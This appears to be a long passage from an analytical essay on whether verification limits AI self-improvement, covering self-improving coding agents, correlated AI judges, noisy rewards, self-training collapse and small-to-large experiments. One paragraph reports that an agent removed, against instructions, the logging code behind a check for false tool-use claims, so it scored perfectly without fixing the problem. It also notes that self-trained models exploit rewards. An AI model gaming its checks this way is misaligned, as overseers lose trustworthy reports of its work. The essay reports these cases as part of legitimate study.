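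The system keeps an archive of agents, which starts with one. In each round it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have produced few offspring. A language model suggests an improvement based on records of the parent's work on benchmark tasks, and the parent makes the change in a copy of its own code. The system tests the new agent on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

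Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which tests programming in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agents gained better tools for viewing and editing files and began to generate several solutions and choose among them.

The system made much less progress when the researchers had it build only on its latest version instead of the archive. Some ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench also scored lower than their own parents. A gate that accepted only immediate improvements would have blocked that lineage, even if it never made a mistake. The strictest reading of premise 1 therefore requires something that can hinder progress, although a stricter system might have found another route.

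Testing had its own failures. In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools, such as by reporting that tests had passed without running them. An automatic check looked for special markers in the agents' logs. One agent got a perfect score by removing the code that recorded the markers, although it had been told not to change that code. The researchers looked at its changes and found that it had disabled the check without fixing the problem.

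The Darwin Gödel Machine shows that a system can improve itself repeatedly without proving that any change is good. But its gains are limited evidence about takeoff, because the agents never trained a new language model and programming benchmarks are among the easiest parts of AI research to check. Gödel's and Löb's theorems and the impossibility result for gates rule out a perfect way to judge successors, but an argument for slow takeoff needs evidence that imperfect ways are too slow or lead to too many serious mistakes.

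The Darwin Gödel Machine still needed a means of evaluation, which the researchers supplied. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) note in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that even this system depends on external benchmarks and human-designed criteria. Some of its successors handle evaluation differently. The Huxley Gödel Machine estimates how productive an agent's descendants will be, so a low score need not count against a promising line, and the Red Queen Gödel Machine improves its evaluators along with its agents. Such systems remain unusual. A survey by Chen and colleagues found that nearly all the work concerned improvement against a fixed external standard, with people auditing the results.

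## How accurate does the judging have to be?

Premise 2 of the verification argument is that weak judging sharply lowers the gain from each cycle of self-improvement. Whether it does depends on how rare good proposals are, how much harm bad ones do and whether mistakes are found later. The worked examples show the effect of these factors with simple arithmetic, using illustrative numbers rather than estimates for any real lab.

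### When good proposals are rare

Suppose AI agents propose 10,000 changes to a training recipe, and 5% of them would help. A verifier that passes 90% of the good proposals and 10% of the bad ones would pass 450 good proposals and 950 bad ones. Only about 32% of the proposals that pass are good, even though the verifier judges 90% of all proposals correctly, because there are 19 times as many bad proposals as good ones.

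A second check can help a lot. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) gives a rule for a series of checks and applies it to drug discovery. A check that passes a share $T$ of the good candidates and a share $F$ of the bad ones multiplies the ratio of good to bad by $T/F$. In the example, the ratio starts at 1 to 19 and $T/F$ is 9. One check makes the ratio 9 to 19. A second makes it 81 to 19, so 81% of what passes both checks is good.

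This assumes that the second check makes its mistakes independently of the first. If the same bad proposals fool both checks, the second adds less, or nothing at all:

| Checks | Good proposals passed | Bad proposals passed | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 9,500 | 5% |
| One check | 450 | 950 | 32% |
| Two checks with independent errors | 405 | 95 | 81% |
| Two checks, where half of the bad proposals that fool the first also fool the second | 405 | 475 | 46% |
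| Two checks with identical errors | 450 | 950 | 32% |

How much these percentages matter depends on how much harm a bad change does. If it does as much harm as a good change does good, a lab that adopts everything that passes one check ends up worse off by the equivalent of 500 good changes. With two independent checks, the lab is better off by 310, and in the half-shared case it is slightly worse off. If bad changes are useless but harmless, one check is enough, and a second makes the lab worse off by rejecting 45 good proposals. Premise 2 is therefore most plausible for changes that can damage a model, for example by improving one ability at the expense of others.

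### Judges that make the same mistakes

AI judges are far from independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten judges, built from five small open models, choose the better of two responses, and compared their choices with trusted answers. The average correlation between two judges' errors, $\rho$, was 0.21. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

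$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

For ten judges, the result is about 3.5. This measures how much information the votes carry about the average error rate, and doesn't directly predict the accuracy of a majority vote. More accurate judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their error correlation was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. With that correlation, the formula gives at most about 1.8 independent judges, however many a lab adds.

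It is unclear how much a lab gains by using a second judge from another company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer. But among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, judges from different companies shared about as many errors as judges from the same one. A different type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge, and found that the two made many of the same mistakes.

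Collecting more verdicts can even increase the acceptance of wrong answers. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed the verdicts of eight AI judges on answers to competition mathematics problems. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Taking a majority of nine verdicts instead of one raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. Wrong answers gained proportionally more, so the extra verdicts were useless. On difficult science questions, however, the same procedure cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised final accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points. Majority voting reinforces the more common verdict, so it helps only where most verdicts are right.

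For self-improvement, the correlation between the proposing system and the judging system matters even more. A lab that uses one model for both jobs risks having a reviewer that accepts the proposer's mistakes. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) used 37 models and nine sets of problems to measure how much more accurate a model's answers became when a verifier filtered them. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a verifier in a different model family, and the gain shrank as the two models' answers became more alike. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found the same weakness in questions about medical images. Each verifier was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced that answer itself, even though it wasn't told which model had written it.

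### More proposals or better judging?

A lab with cheap AI labour might try to make up for poor judging by generating more proposals. Suppose it gives each of $N$ proposals a score and adopts the one with the highest score. If scores and true quality both follow bell curves, the expected improvement over an average proposal is

$$\text{expected gain} = r \times \sigma \times E[\max \text{ of } N].$$

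Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality, $r$ is the correlation between score and quality, and the last factor is the expected highest value among $N$ draws from a standard bell curve. The correlation enters because a proposal whose score is one standard deviation above average is, on average, only $r$ standard deviations better in quality. The last factor grows very slowly, from about 2.5 for a hundred proposals to 3.85 for ten thousand:

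| Number of proposals | Gain when r = 0.3 | Gain when r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75σ | 1.50σ |
| 10,000 | 1.16σ | 2.31σ |
| 1,000,000 | 1.46σ | 2.92σ |

Choosing from a hundred proposals with the better judge is worth more than choosing from a million with the worse one. When proposals are easy to generate, a lab will keep adding them until one more is worth almost nothing, so judging becomes the scarce input. At $r = 0.3$, going from 10,000 proposals to 20,000 adds only about 0.05σ, and the lab has to score all the extra ones. Raising $r$ from 0.3 to 0.4 adds 0.39σ. Catalini similarly argues in economic terms that making a scarce input abundant moves the bottleneck elsewhere, in this case from having ideas to checking them.

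Drug discovery may be a historical example. Scannell and Bosley cite an estimate that, over the 1980s and 1990s, new methods increased the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year perhaps 800-fold. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. In their model, when good candidates are rare, a change of 0.1 in the correlation between a screening test's results and outcomes in patients can outweigh a tenfold or even hundredfold change in the number of candidates screened. They suggest that the industry ran out of diseases for which it had good tests, but this is a hypothesis, and other causes could also have raised costs. AI labs can also test ideas much faster than drug companies can run clinical trials.

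The result depends on the bell curves. If a few proposals are enormously better than the rest, as in Catalini's comparison with lottery tickets, even a poor judge may notice them, and a huge search can be worthwhile. If the judge occasionally makes enormous errors, the top score is more likely to come from one of those errors. The correlation can also fall when a system optimizes for the score.

When a verifier only passes or fails proposals, there is a firm limit. Iyengar derives it for a lab that picks at random among the proposals that pass. Let $s$ be the chance that a proposal passes and $a$ the chance that it is good and passes. With $N$ proposals, the chance of picking a good one is

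$$P_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

In the earlier example, $a = 0.045$ and $s = 0.14$. With a hundred proposals, there is a 99% chance that at least one is good, but only a 32% chance that the lab picks a good one, and adding more proposals cannot raise that 32%. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had already pointed out this ceiling for programs that models write and test. When they penalized accepting wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten. In Iyengar's data, a small language model given enough attempts found a correct answer to 98% of mathematics problems, but its most common answer was right for only about 43% of them.

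The ceiling is lowest on the hardest problems. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) shows that the more attempts a model needs before an answer passes, the more likely that answer is to be wrong. If only one proposal in a thousand is good, less than 1% of those that pass the verifier in the example are good.

A fixed test can also become easier to fool as models improve. Iyengar compared 17 models on a standard set of programming problems, using more thorough tests to find wrong programs that had passed the original tests. The original tests passed 1.5% of the weakest model's wrong programs but 31% of GPT-4o's, presumably because a stronger model's mistakes are subtler. When the verifier gave scores, adjusting the pass mark for each model removed the effect, but a lab can't do this with a test that returns only pass or fail. Premise 1 requires the judge to keep up with each generation of models,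 which an unchanged judge may fail to do.

### Learning from unreliable verdicts

In the examples so far, each verdict was a decision to adopt something. In reinforcement learning, a verdict has a smaller role. The model attempts a problem many times, the verifier rewards some of the attempts, and training makes similar attempts more likely. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) asked whether the verifier's errors only slow this process or change where it ends up.

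Their answer depends on $J = T - F$, the share of good answers that the verifier rewards minus the share of bad ones. In their model, the proportion of bad answers, $p$, changes at the rate

$$\dot{p} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed of learning and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If $J$ is positive, bad answers eventually disappear, and a less accurate verifier only makes this take longer. If $J$ is negative, they take over. Rad and colleagues saw the same switch when they trained a small model to write programs and deliberately corrupted its rewards.

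This is the best reason to doubt premise 2 as a general claim. The verifier in the first example, which passes twice as many bad proposals as good ones, has a $J$ of 0.8 and would work well for training a model. It is nine times as likely to reward any given good answer as any given bad one, and its mistakes average out over many attempts. The base rate of good answers also rises as the model learns, and when half of the model's answers are good, 90% of the answers the verifier rewards are good.

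*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested the prediction with natural errors by training models from three families using real test suites that let some wrong answers through. Those answers did not become more common. However, if a particular wrong answer always passes while right answers pass 90% of the time, training will favour the wrong one, even if the verifier does well overall.

The model must also produce a right answer occasionally, or training has nothing to reinforce. Rad and colleagues' result is therefore about improving at tasks a model can already sometimes do. Training also needs a great many verdicts, which a lab can collect for short programming problems but not for decisions such as whether to scale up a new recipe. A lab makes that decision once, and the base-rate calculation applies to it in full.

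### When errors build up

Self-improvement involves long chains of changes, each building on earlier ones. If 95% of accepted changes are sound and errors are independent, the chance that 20 in a row are sound is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. For 100 in a row, it is about 0.6%. However, a lab doesn't need an unbroken run of sound changes. Software companies constantly release programs with faults and then repair them.

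The accuracy required depends on whether errors show up and whether the lab can undo them. Suppose one change in 20 is faulty and the lab notices each fault five changes later. It goes back to the version before the fault and redoes the faulty change and the five that followed. If we ignore new faults in the repeated work, the lab does the work of about 26 changes for every 20 it keeps, so progress slows by less than a quarter. If the lab takes 50 changes to notice a fault, repairs take up most of its time, and it may not be able to tell which change caused the fault.

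How easily a lab can undo an error depends on where the error ends up. Chen and colleagues note that a mistake in a single answer disappears when the task ends, and that developers can reverse a bad update to a model's weights. But if many agents share a library of skills (saved instructions and code), a corrupted skill can spread among them. They also describe a study of repeated training runs on programming tasks in which performance rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero, even though the rewards came from a real test of correctness. A lab that kept an earlier copy of the model could restore it and would lose only time and computing power.

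Errors are most dangerous when they damage the judge. Suppose again that 5% of accepted changes are faulty, but that each fault goes unnoticed and worsens the next generation's judging, adding two percentage points to the error rate. The expected error rate then grows by 2% of itself with every change, so it doubles after about 35 changes and reaches 20% after about 70. The judge may be unable to detect the damage, but an outside check that doesn't depend on the judge can stop this growth.

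A model's judging can also lag behind its other abilities even when the test is sound. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught models invented facts and then trained them on corrected versions. The models began giving the new answers but still said yes when asked whether the old ones were right. A model could therefore stop making a mistake itself but still approve it in another system's work.

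### Can a model improve by judging itself?

The most extreme case is a system that learns only from its own judgments. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model could gain this way. They had each model answer every question 128 times and score its own answers. The generation–verification gap was the accuracy of the answers selected by the model's scores, minus the accuracy of all its answers. They measured the gap before any retraining so that they could separate the value of the model's judgment from side effects of training, such as learning to put answers in the right format.

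With suitable methods of scoring, larger models had larger gaps on mathematics problems, relative to the room they had for improvement. But Song and colleagues found little or no gap in several cases:

- The smallest models generally gained nothing from judging their own mathematics, even though they solved some of the problems.
- On factual questions, the gap was below one percentage point for every model, including one that answered 41% of the questions correctly. They suggested that a model which doesn't know a fact can't check it either.
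- On small sudoku puzzles, where checking a solution is easy in principle, only the largest models gained. One solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and selecting among its answers added 17 points.

The sudoku result matters for takeoff because it shows that a given system can be unable to check a task that is easy to check.

Later work has qualified these findings. Davidson and colleagues did find a gap for facts, because models learned to recognize a fact before they could recall it, but the gap usually closed once the models had seen the fact often enough. Lu and colleagues found that newer reasoning models gained very little from checking their own answers, which seems to conflict with the growing gaps that Song and colleagues measured. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work as they solve a problem. One family did so in 96% of its answers, compared with 1–2% for older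 families. A small gap can therefore mean that a model has already applied its judgment while solving the problem, not that its judgment is poor.

Song and colleagues also repeated the cycle, training models on the answers those models had selected and then measuring the gap again. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds in both small and large models. The models became more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. Song and colleagues think the models failed to recognize rare correct answers, so the training taught them not to produce those answers.

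The same limit appears in more recent training methods. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, studied reinforcement learning in which models generate their own rewards. In one version, a model answers a problem many times and rewards whichever answer is most common. At first, this worked as well as training with the correct answers. Later, the model's accuracy fell while its rewards kept rising. All five methods they tested eventually declined, and the collapse came after about 1,000 training steps with the most stable settings.

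He and colleagues explain the pattern by proving that, under certain assumptions, the majority-vote method makes a model ever more committed to the answer it initially preferred. If the model starts by giving the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, training drives the wrong answer towards 100%. When the researchers trained a small model on 25 problems, one at a time, its preferred answer switched between right and wrong in only three cases. Self-training helps at first because the answers models prefer are often right, but it can't correct a mistake the model is confident about.

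The number of training problems matters too. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) cites a finding that this kind of training was stable on 128 problems or fewer, but models learned to exploit the reward when trained on 512 or more. It attributes the collapse to interactions between problems, because training on one changes the model's answers to others. Small amounts of self-training can therefore be useful, but scaling it up doesn't produce continuing improvement.

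Outside checks seem to avoid this collapse. In preliminary experiments, He and colleagues got steadier improvement when they based rewards on problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. They argue that outside checks such as compilers and proof checkers remain equally reliable as models get better. That is true of proof checkers, but Iyengar's results show that stronger models fool incomplete sets of tests more often.

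These experiments are good evidence that a closed loop of self-judgment runs out of improvements. They are much weaker evidence about AI research as a whole, where the loop isn't closed because every training run gives the lab information that its models did not already have.

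## Experiments and cheap checks in place of judgment

Machine learning researchers who are unsure whether an idea works can often run an experiment to find out. For example, a team with a new optimizer can train a small model with it in an afternoon. This is the strongest reply to premises 3 and 4 of the verification argument, that much of AI research is hard to check and that experiments and metrics can't make up for this. How much of AI research the reply applies to depends on how much time and compute experiments take and how well small ones predict the results of large ones.

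### A ranking of verifiers

In their survey of self-improvement, Chen and colleagues rank verifiers by reliability. The more reliable verifiers can handle fewer tasks. Formal checkers rank first because they never accept a false result. Execution feedback, which means running something and observing what happens, is reliable but incomplete, since a program can pass every test and still be wrong. Learned judges, such as reward models and language models that grade answers, are only as good as their understanding of the task. A model's own signals, such as its confidence in an answer, are the easiest to obtain and the easiest to game.

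Typical research tasks fit into the ranking roughly like this:

| Verifier | Research tasks that suit it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Formal checkers | Proving that a rewritten algorithm gives the same output as the original | Someone has to state the goal in formal terms |
| Execution feedback | Testing code, timing it, comparing two training runs | A good result may not hold under other conditions |
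| Learned judges | Grading open-ended answers, reviewing research proposals | The judge may lack the necessary competence |
| A model's own signals | Choosing among answers when no outside check exists | The signal shares the model's errors |

Much of AI research falls under execution feedback, which is why the field looks easier to check than most. But the ranking doesn't account for how long that feedback takes, so a one-second software test and a three-month training run both count as execution feedback. It also applies only after someone has chosen a goal, and Chen and colleagues exclude that choice from the ranking.

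### Checks that take seconds or minutes

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company repeats with each model it releases and that relies entirely on easy checks. Anthropic gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Data Science Dojo reports a figure of 69.61 for the later Claude Mythos 5, on what appears to be the same test.

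Comparing the models with each other and with people shows that AI systems went from slightly worse than an expert to far better within a year on a task where they could check each attempt almost at once. This comparison is more informative than the size of the speedup, which depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Anthropic warns against reading the speedup as a real-world gain, and the figures do not mean that it now trains its models 52 times faster.

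Easy checks also help with repairs. When a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of Anthropic's training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the affected computers and very little explanation. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the debugging option that caused the crashes, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days. Claude had to make many guesses, but a wrong one set the work back very little.

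The best-known gains of this kind in a company's real systems come from AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025. A language model writes variations on a program, an automatic evaluator scores each one, and the system builds on the best. Chen and colleagues list three results that Google used in its own AI infrastructure: faster code for multiplying matrices, better scheduling of work in data centres and simpler circuits for its AI chips. They call this the clearest example of AI output feeding back into AI development. In 2026, other projects applied the same method to the layout of code in very large software systems and to encryption programs for AI chips.

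Speeding up code is a form of self-improvement that requires almost no research judgment, but the gain from each speedup is limited. If one piece of code accounts for 10% of a training run's time, making it infinitely fast saves only 10%. An AI company would also eventually run out of inefficient code, although new models and chips keep creating more.

Cheap checks can fail too. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) describes a bug in a program for normalizing the numbers inside a model. At one particular model size, the bug let the model see part of the text it was supposed to predict, so its error was extremely low. Tests on a smaller model had missed the bug. Sengupta found it by testing at the actual size, but an automated system that kept every change with a lower error would have kept the bug as a major improvement.

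### From small training runs to large ones

Many changes to a training recipe affect what a model learns, so a lab can't check them with a stopwatch. It tests them on small models and hopes that the results hold for large ones. The simplest way is to train one small model with each recipe and choose the winner. Another is to train models of several sizes and extrapolate, using the fact that a model's loss (its error in predicting text) tends to fall along a smooth curve as training compute rises. Researchers call such a curve a scaling law. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, use one of the form

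$$L(C) = \frac{B}{C^{\alpha}} + E.$$

$C$ is the amount of compute, and $E$ is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. $B$ sets how far the loss is above $E$ when $C = 1$, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly that gap shrinks as $C$ grows. The lab fits $B$, $\alpha$ and $E$ to its small runs and uses them to predict the loss of the large one. A second, S-shaped curve converts the predicted loss into a predicted benchmark score.

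Extrapolating from runs of several sizes can reverse the verdict from a single small run. Suppose that $C$ is compute, measured in multiples of one small run, and that an old recipe has a loss of $2 + C^{-0.05}$ and a new one has a loss of $2 + 1.02\,C^{-0.06}$. In the small run, the new recipe looks worse, at 3.02 against 3.00. The curves cross at about 7 times the compute, and at 10,000 times the new recipe's loss is lower by 0.044. A lab that tested only the smallest size would reject the new recipe. A lab that also tested at 10 and 100 times the compute could notice the crossing, but it would need accurate measurements because the gap at 10 times is only 0.003.

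Small training runs can often predict which of two datasets will produce the better large model. Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets, in sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). For every pair of datasets, they checked whether small models performed better with the same one as the largest models did. Results from models with 150 million parameters predicted the better dataset about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Eight methods of fitting scaling laws did no better for the same compute.

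Some wrong verdicts are due to poor measurement. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) divided the spread of different models' scores on a benchmark by the amount that one model's score fluctuated near the end of training. This ratio correlated at 0.79 with how often small models gave the right verdict. On a benchmark of science questions, the scores of models with a billion parameters varied by up to 1.7 percentage points over the last 30 checkpoints of a training run. Small models are most likely to give the wrong verdict when the candidates are nearly equal, and then a wrong choice often does little harm.

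Small experiments can lead a lab to choose the wrong data for an expensive training run. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained small models on two versions of the same dataset. A slight change in the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's weights, reversed which version performed better. This happened because each dataset has its own best settings. Small tests usually keep the settings fixed for fairness, but a lab adjusts them to the chosen dataset before a large run.

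Wang and colleagues then compared 23 datasets. At standard learning rates, the dataset rankings from small models had a correlation below 0.75 with those from larger, individually tuned models. Choosing a dataset based on the small models could leave the larger model's loss more than 0.25 higher than necessary. At much lower learning rates, the correlation rose above 0.92. Changing this one setting made the small models a much more reliable verifier, although the whole project took more than 20,000 training runs.

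Better measurements can also get more information from small models. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that small models' benchmark scores are often noisy or no better than chance, and that their loss on general text predicts later performance poorly. But *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that small models can be used to predict how large ones will respond to a change in data, even on tests where the small models score no better than chance. Magnusson and colleagues similarly found information that counting a model's right answers misses, by measuring how much probability the model gave to the right answer. On five benchmarks, more than 80% of the verdicts reached this way were correct, with 0.01% of the compute of the larger run.

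Changes to the optimizer or model design raise a different problem, because their benefit can depend on scale. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 optimizers and found that most of the previously claimed advantages over AdamW, a standard optimizer, disappeared once both sides were carefully tuned. The remaining advantage shrank as models grew. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) puts the compute saving at about 1.4 times for models with 100 million parameters and 1.1 times for those with 1.2 billion. It adds that differences in how well researchers tune AdamW can shift such figures by 0.2 to 0.3, enough to account for much of the effect.

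A gain that shrinks in larger models may still be recoverable. In *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026), starting training from smaller random weights lowered the loss by about 0.05 in a model with 100 million parameters but by only 0.003 in one with 1.5 billion. The researchers traced the decline to two parts of the model's design, changed them and restored the gain. Other designs need to change as the model grows. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) describes a variant that became less efficient than its reference model at the largest training budgets when only its middle layers grew.

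Small tests can also underestimate a great idea. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), transformers needed 7.9 times less compute than an older design, the LSTM, to reach a modest loss, but 29 times less to reach a much lower one. A small test would have shown that transformers were better but greatly understated their advantage.

These findings show that small runs are much better than guessing and that researchers can improve them. They don't establish a single rate at which results from small runs hold at larger scale. The 80% figure applies to choices between datasets, and most of the studies stop at around a billion parameters, far below the size of leading models.

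### What agents find with cheap experiments

AI agents have begun to run this kind of search themselves. Fortune (2026) reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent experiment for two days on the training of a small language model. Only about 3% of its 700 experiments succeeded, but the 20 improvements it found together shortened the training of a larger, though still small, model by 11%. *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* notes that Karpathy had already tuned this code well, and that every improvement carried over from a 12-layer model to a 24-layer one. This wasn't a controlled study, but the agent did find improvements that an expert had missed.

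*Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a more systematic version. AI agents had 100 experiments per search, each training a model for up to ten minutes. They pursued nine goals, such as a smaller model or lower memory use, while keeping the model's predictions above a minimum quality. The researchers then gave the discoveries to another search, which could combine and modify them to build a better model. After an hour of training, that model had a loss of 2.544, against 2.617 for the original design with the same compute. This training run was only six times as long as a ten-minute experiment, so the increase in scale was small.

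In the same study, a simple method ranked second overall, ahead of several more elaborate systems. It tried one change at a time and kept whatever helped. When experiments require so few resources, trial and error can replace a lot of planning.

However, even short experiments can become a project's bottleneck. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) found that running experiments takes longer than generating ideas when developers train research agents by reinforcement learning. The researchers replaced the experiments with a model that predicted their results, and corrected for some of its errors. Training became 3 to 4 times faster, and the agents performed better than with standard methods. The model's predictions are less reliable than results from real experiments, but training can still work as long as the errors average out.

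### How many runs does a 1% gain take?

Runs of the same recipe differ by chance. A number called the seed fixes the random choices in each run, which are the starting weights and the order of the data. Loss often varies little between seeds. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured a standard deviation of about 0.008 for models with 300 million parameters. Sengupta measured 0.0036 for smaller models, about 0.1% of their loss of around 3.7.

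Benchmark scores vary more. Magnusson and colleagues found standard deviations of up to two percentage points between runs of billion-parameter models. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), one training method changed a 3-billion-parameter model's score on a grammar benchmark by between −0.3 and +0.9 points, depending on the seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that its comparisons between recipes had treated this noise as zero. The measured noise was roughly twice the error that would usually have been reported.

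Suppose that a change improves a score by 1% and that the standard deviation between runs is also 1%. Researchers commonly accept a 5% risk of detecting a difference that isn't real and want an 80% chance of detecting one that is. With $\sigma$ for the noise and $\delta$ for the gain, the number of runs needed with each recipe is

$$n = 2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2 \approx 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

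Since the noise equals the gain, the lab needs about 16 runs of each recipe, or 32 in total. In the earlier optimizer example, eight runs of each made the expected difference twice its standard error. But even when the gain is real, the measured difference would fall below that threshold about half the time.

The number of runs does not depend on the model's size, but the cost does. The next table assumes that each GPU, the type of chip labs use for training, costs $3 per hour. The GPT-2 figure comes from *Karpathy's Autoresearch* (Bansal, 2026), which reports that a model at the level of GPT-2, a leading language model in 2019, now takes about two hours to train on eight GPUs. The two largest runs are illustrative.

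| One training run | GPU-hours | Cost of one run | Cost of 32 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes on one GPU | 0.17 | $0.50 | $16 |
| GPT-2-level model, two hours on 8 GPUs | 16 | $48 | $1,500 |
| One week on 1,000 GPUs | 168,000 | $500,000 | $16 million |
| Three months on 50,000 GPUs | 108 million | $320 million | $10 billion |

At the GPT-2 level, the eight GPUs could finish all 32 runs in under three days. At the largest scale, the same test would take eight years if the lab did the runs one at a time, or 1.6 million GPUs if it did them all at once. Halving the gain to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed, so detecting a gain of 0.5% would take about 125 runs in total. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) applied a similar calculation to speech models and found that one comparison would need 94 runs per recipe, which it treats as more than anyone would train.

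How hard a 1% improvement is to detect also depends on what improves by 1%. A 1% fall in loss would be easy to detect at Sengupta's noise level, even with one run of each recipe, but that is a big gain. The third most valuable of the five changes Sengupta tested lowered the loss by about 1%, and it involved replacing most of the model's attention layers. A change that saves 1% of training compute is a much smaller improvement. On the old recipe's curve in the scaling-law example, it would lower the small run's loss by only 0.0005, and detecting that would take about 800 runs of each recipe. If a change makes exactly the same calculations run 1% faster, the lab can measure the gain by timing them.

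Labs can learn more from each run by testing changes in combination. Sengupta tested 16 combinations of the five changes with two seeds each. Every change was present in half of the 32 runs, so all the runs helped to estimate every effect. Separate tests of the same size would have taken up to 160 runs. They would also have missed a problem with one change, an attention gate. It lowered the loss by 0.019 when Sengupta added it to the basic model, but on average it made almost no difference in the combinations. However, this design can't fully separate the effect of one change from certain interactions among the others. Testing all combinations avoids this, but twenty changes have over a million combinations.

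A lab can also test several changes together. Twenty changes that each save 1% of compute save about 18% combined, and in the same example, two or three runs of each recipe would be enough to detect that. However, the combined result doesn't show which changes helped, so a few harmful ones can go unnoticed.

A second test is especially important after a long search. If 700 useless changes each had a one-in-forty chance of looking like an improvement, 17 or 18 would do so on average. That is close to the number of improvements Karpathy's agent found, but lucky results would be unlikely to make a larger model train 11% faster.

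### Training runs that nobody can repeat

Repeated tests become rare well before models reach the largest scale. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) notes that few comparisons of pre-training methods repeat their runs with new seeds, and it mentions two, with models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, that ran each method only once. Because a full-scale run takes months, a lab normally tests only the recipe it chose at that scale, and only once.

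It is hard to learn how reliable small tests are for choosing a training recipe. Magnusson and colleagues point out that labs have usually justified a recipe by showing that it produced a good model, or that they predicted its performance accurately. Neither result shows that another recipe would have been worse. Heineman and colleagues note that testing these choices requires training several large models, which most developers can't afford. The best public evidence therefore comes from models small enough to train repeatedly, and labs have to assume that the same patterns hold at larger scales.

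During a full-scale run, the lab can compare the loss with its forecast and stop if the two diverge. But the run tests dozens of changes at once, so the lab can't tell from a good result which of them helped.

Imperfect transfer would slow progress without necessarily stopping it. Suppose a lab has to accept or reject twenty changes of equal importance, half of them good and half bad. If it judges 80% of each kind correctly, it accepts eight good changes and two bad ones. If a bad change does as much harm as a good one does good, the net gain is equal to six good changes out of a possible ten. This calculation would be too optimistic if the harm appeared only at full scale or if one bad change could ruin the whole run.

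### Is most progress incremental?

Anthropic argues that much of the work that advances AI can be automated, because AI systems are already successful at running experiments. It says that breakthroughs such as the transformer arrive years apart and that most progress in between is incremental. Researchers make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Anthropic says Claude is now very good at this kind of work. Even if Claude never acquires good research judgment, Anthropic argues, people could concentrate on setting directions, which it estimates is a single-digit percentage of the work, and each researcher would direct far more research than before.

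Anthropic discusses the obvious objection that choosing what to work on may matter most. Someone also has to choose the experiments, and how much that choice matters depends on how much time and compute a failure uses. Karpathy's agent needed 35 experiments for each success. At ten minutes each, they take less than six hours. If each took a week on a large cluster, they would take eight months. Doubling the share of experiments that succeed saves as much as halving the time and compute each one uses. Quick, small experiments can therefore make up for poor judgment, but good judgment becomes valuable when experiments are slow or need a lot of compute.

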